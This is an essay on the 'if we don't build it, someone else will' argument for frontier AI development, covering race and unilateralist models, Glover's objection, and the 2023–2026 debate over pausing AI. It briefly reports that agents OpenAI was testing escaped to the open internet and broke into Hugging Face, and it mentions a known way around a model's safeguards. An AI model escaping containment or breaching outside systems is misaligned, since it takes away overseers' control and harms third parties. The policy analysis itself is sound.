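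Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that the company wasn't confident this would go well. Its research reason for building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time, was that some safety problems might appear only in such systems, so people who want to solve them need to have one. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, likewise told the US Senate that the need for safety research on frontier systems was a major reason the company exists. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

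This argument is more than "someone else will", but it still depends on that forecast. If frontier development would stop without companies like Anthropic, the easiest way to avoid the problems of frontier systems would be not to build them.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the replaceability argument looks like this:

- If we don't build the system, someone else will build it at about the same time.
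- Theirs will be at least as dangerous as ours would have been.
- Our refusal would have no other good effects.
- Building it is wrong only if refusing would lead to a better outcome.
- Therefore it isn't wrong for us to build it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. One premise is that someone else will build it.

If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of building a certain system by some date, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If one developer withdraws, that chance falls only to 87%. People who argue "if we don't build it, someone else will" have this situation in mind, and they are nearly right about it.

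Suppose the withdrawal also halves the other nine developers' chances, from 20% to 10% each. The chance that anyone succeeds then falls to 61%, even though the technology is the same, because the nine were reacting to the tenth. Some of them may have been building only because they were afraid of losing to it, or investors and regulators may have taken its withdrawal as a warning. The argument therefore depends on the others' choices being independent of one's own, which was not the case in the founding of OpenAI.

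Dependence can also raise the chance of success when a developer withdraws. If the tenth developer's staff and customers go to its rivals and raise their chances to 25% each, the overall chance rises to about 92%. So to predict the effect of its withdrawal, a developer has to find out how the others would respond, and can't assume that they'd slow down either.

The developers in the example are also equally good, which favours the argument. Suppose instead that one leader has a 60% chance of succeeding and each of nine followers has a 5% chance. Someone succeeds 75% of the time if the leader takes part and 37% of the time if it doesn't, even though its decision has no effect on the followers. The argument is therefore a much better excuse for the tenth-best laboratory than for the best one.

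A small difference may still matter. The drop from 89% to 87% is 2.7 percentage points before rounding. If the system would kill a million people, that is about 27,000 expected deaths.

### Two models of why somebody builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

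A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level times *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which has a one in *n* chance with *n* teams. These effects balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), and if that is more than 1, teams choose a safety level of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

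With µ = 1 and full enmity, a single team takes every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. With two teams the risk is 50%, with three it is 67%, and with five it is 80%. Halving the enmity among five teams brings the risk down to 60%, and so does doubling µ, which makes skill matter more relative to recklessness. Information is usually harmful. If two bitter rivals learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close competitor dares not slow down. (More teams are not always worse. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.)

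In this model somebody always builds the AI, which is the first premise of the replaceability argument. Yet if one of three teams drops out, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because the remaining two are under less pressure. A developer can therefore make the outcome worse by taking part, even if someone else would have built the AI anyway.

The teams in the model race because its rules don't let them stay out or make a deal, so it doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that a race is unavoidable. With two bitter rivals, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 at the equilibrium, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both would want an agreement to take full precautions if each could check that the other was keeping it, which is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements. How well anyone could check is a practical question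 about AI that the model doesn't address.

People can also build something dangerous without being rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the person with the highest estimate, who has probably overestimated.

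Suppose an action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The paper's historical examples include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done so before him.

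This gives some support to the forecast in Gabor's law when many people can act. But it shouldn't reassure someone who is about to act, because if others could have built the thing and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that this person is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in one simple version of the problem, four people who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. People who can communicate may do better by sharing their evidence or deciding as a group.

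The unilateralist's curse can also make agreements harder to reach. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, one country can block it by wrongly judging it harmful. That is a reason to design agreements that still work if a country refuses to join, but it doesn't show that no agreement can succeed.

### Glover's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the morality of this argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), long before people applied it to AI. He discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to find anything it wouldn't excuse, because there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

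Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover argues as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and that he accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. He therefore doesn't use the reply that some acts are wrong whoever else would do them. He objects instead that "someone else will" doesn't establish that the total results are the same.

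The scientist who refuses the job can do useful research instead, which whoever takes the job might not have done. Colleagues may think the work more respectable if someone they admire accepts it. A refusal on principle has an effect that an unsuccessful applicant's disappointment does not, and it lets the scientist campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. In the example of the ten developers, a spiral lowers the figure from 87% to 61%.

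Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough to make taking the job wrong. It may be defensible if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work. So the objection is weakest for a junior engineer whose departure nobody would notice, while the founders of a famous laboratory would find it much harder to claim that their choices influence no one.

### The more careful builder

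Glover's reasoning allows defenders of AI companies to reply that if the total result is what matters, and a company's system would be safer than the one that would otherwise come first, then building it may be better than refusing. This version of the argument assumes that a rival's system would be *more* dangerous, rather than at least as dangerous, and reaches the stronger conclusion that the company ought to build its own.

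Glover's scientist tries a version of this too, planning to take the job and work as slowly as possible without being fired. Glover worries about what years of such pretence would do to the scientist's character. A company that openly says it is trying to be careful doesn't have that problem, but it has to stay near the front to have any influence, which takes money and speed. In the race model, if one of two equally matched teams took full precautions while its rival took half, the careful team would win only one time in eight.

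To assess the reply, one would want to know whether the company gives up speed or revenue when safety requires it, whether its competitors adopt its methods, and whether researchers could have done the same safety work without building another frontier system. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak finds the statement unpersuasive on these points. He objects that Anthropic didn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, which all push toward going faster, or explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety research.

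In the statement, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. This is some evidence that the company was willing to hold back when it might have been first. But it held back for less than a year, and the episode doesn't show what a careful company would do if waiting meant losing most of its customers.

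The effect on rivals is the hardest part to measure. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google. Some OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk founded another competitor, xAI. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than the others, and each added a team to the race. Even if one company's models are safer than its competitors', the company may not have helped, because its competitors might have taken more care if it had never existed.

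## The dispute over whether pausing AI is futile, 2023 to 2026

### A letter and an essay

In December 2022 Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had noticed that people who thought AI might kill everyone hardly ever discussed slowing it down. They tended to assume it was impossible and looked for a technical fix instead. Grace argued that they had given up without checking. Slowing down includes many things short of a worldwide ban, such as researchers choosing other projects or regulators demanding more evidence. Societies already slow down plenty of valuable work, including medical research.

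Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race, in which the winner ordinarily gets something worth having. If an unsafe AI would kill everyone, including its builders, a country gains nothing by building it first, and a rival that understands this has the same reason to stop. This argument holds only if the rival believes in the danger, but she thought people had dismissed persuasion before trying it.

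Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked governments to step in if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't then training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule, not agreeing to pause. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI that July.

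The voluntary pause failed, but that is weaker evidence about a compulsory one, which no government tried. The letter also gave no company a reason to expect its competitors to stop. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a scheme that addresses part of this problem. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause, and the others would pause related work until they had suitable precautions.

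### "I don't think it's going to happen"

In the US Senate, the idea of a pause got little further. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme, looking for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. By her count, ten of sixteen participants came from the technology industry. (She also says that 21 people testified, so the exact share is unclear.)

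One of the shared assumptions was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a pause as unfeasible, even though he knew that experts had asked for one. Bengio and Russell both testified at that hearing.

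Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each theme came up, so her study doesn't show how common the assumption was. She also did not trace who persuaded whom. Dally, for instance, spoke at the third hearing, after Blumenthal had dismissed the pause at the second. But she is right that Blumenthal's reasoning is odd. Legislators can change a shortage of rules, and when he predicted that nobody would impose a pause, he was partly predicting his own behaviour. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that the government license the developers of the most advanced models, so he seems to have thought that inevitability ruled out a pause but not other regulation.

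Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest why the assumption of inevitability may reinforce itself. They use the term "transformationalists" for people who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly. They trace many of this group's arguments to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In 1983 Vinge asserted that a technological singularity was inevitable, meaning a point where machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because there was so much to gain from them. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in transformative AI creates competitive pressure to get there first. The motive Vinge described therefore drives mainly people who already accept his conclusion, much as missile designers' expectations drove them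 in MacKenzie's account.

This can't be the whole explanation for the race, since companies would compete over a very profitable product even if they had no theory of history. The same belief can also lead people to favor a pause. Someone who expects AI to transform everything, and doubts that anyone can control it, has a better reason to want one than someone who expects AI to be another kind of office software.

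### The case for futility and a draft treaty

People can think a pause is futile without believing in any law of history. If the United States stops, China can carry on and may gain a decisive advantage. Even if both stop, training gets cheaper every year, so companies and countries that are now far behind will eventually be able to do what only the leaders can do today. People can already download open-weight models and improve them in private, and no government can recall the copies. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so each side will suspect the other of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

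In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, tried to answer these arguments with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They accept much of the argument about rivals, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules on anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that puts pressure on everyone else, first through diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting a rogue project. The halt might last for decades, though people could go on using existing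 AI.

The treaty's main limit is a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 operations.

A fixed limit on the number of operations used in training would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, so developers could train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think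 it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. However, a single discovery can badly weaken such a scheme. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, and an approach unlike present methods might need far less hardware still.

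Timing is the main difficulty with open-weight models. The treaty's limits on hardware would restrict how far people could improve models they had already downloaded, but would not make a dangerous model safe once its developer had published it. Scher and colleagues say that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments will have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is more invasive. This is a good argument against delaying a pause, but a much weaker argument against pausing at all.

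The proposal would verify compliance by monitoring chips. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, so it is easier to monitor than most software. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level, but only a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which medium-sized runs need approval. The limit on cluster size would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the approval requirement.

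Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well the checks would catch a secret state project. A country that openly quit the treaty would still have its chips and might build superintelligence quickly. The United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but less so with each delay, particularly if AI systems learn to do AI research and find more efficient training methods. They also say that neither government was worried enough to sign. Their unwillingness is a serious obstacle, but governments sometimes change their minds.

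### From the June order to the December bills

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a release within days. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, citing a known way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It trained a filter to block the method and restored access worldwide by July 1. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

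Anthropic complied but objected that people could get similar capabilities from other public models, a version of the replaceability argument. Compliance was easy to check because any customer could see that the models were gone. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training anything, and a company that withdraws a model still has it. Perez adds that the order was an export-control measure and that Congress had passed no law saying who may halt an AI system, or on what evidence.

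A month later OpenAI unilaterally paused its model training. It disclosed on July 21 that AI agents it was testing had escaped to the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the pause was a reaction to an accident, it is weak evidence of whether a company would stop for longer as a precaution. Days later, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, which they called "pacing the frontier", Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, took the phrase to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level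 of capability, which covers training as well as release.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints as capabilities grow. He also wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit". The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all backed his proposal within the day, as Perez notes. Altman, who had written in 2015 that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, now suggested that President Trump and President Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

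Trump replied that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also cast the proposal as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Its commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Each government thought the slowdown would help the other.

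The Chinese side had some reason to be suspicious, because the same essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. China's rejection of this package is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept an equal limit that both sides could check.

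Critics elsewhere objected to the motive or the effect. A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the essay was a self-serving attempt to protect a vanishing lead. That may be so, but a policy can benefit a company and still work. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The objection in his title is strong against the United States slowing down alone, but it is strong against a joint slowdown only if China could cheat without verification catching it.

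Trump and Xi met later that month. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also agreed on what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government had agreed to limit training or release, but they had agreed to talk less than two weeks after both dismissed a slowdown.

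Anthropic then delayed its own next model. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (2026), the company postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January 2027. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve its security and safety work. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) describes a delayed release instead. If the Chinese report is right, Anthropic briefly held back training without waiting for anyone else. Yet on December 6 Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. He said the US should pause only if China did (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He would support a global pause that countries could verify, but thought it very unlikely, especially for long. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown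 Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he preferred to slow everyone down through national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on copying models. Apparently he accepted a six-week delay because Anthropic would lose little of its position.

In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI in mid-September. By December 4, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Only the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could mean restricting training, and most of its measures would not take effect for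 18 months.

### How far behind is "someone else"?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On these figures, an American company that stopped improving its models for about three months would lose its lead over Kimi's developer.

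But the gap measures how recently the leaders' public models were as good as Kimi is now, not how fast Kimi's developer would advance with nobody ahead of it. That speed depends partly on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a November 2026 Reuters report, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

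If the leaders stopped, a follower would catch up and then have nobody to copy. If copying had accounted for half of its speed, a year's worth of progress would then take two years. If copying had accounted for only a tenth, it would take about thirteen months. The leaders' decision therefore has a large effect on what "someone else" can do in the first case, but very little in the second.

Distillation is also a reason to treat release and training differently. Rivals can copy a model this way only if they can get its outputs, so a company can slow them by keeping a new model private, even if it goes on training. If it stops training but keeps selling its best model, they can catch up. But keeping a model private doesn't reduce the danger it poses inside the company, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

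Not everyone who opposes a pause thinks it would fail. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 opposed one because progress might never restart. If that could happen, AI is not inevitable. Leach found a similar contradiction in the Senate, where industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. An opponent could argue that a pause might either collapse or last forever, and that both would be bad, but the more likely a permanent halt is, the weaker the claim that a pause is futile. Bostrom's conjecture makes an exception if development effectively stops, which the LessWrong essay warns a pause could cause.
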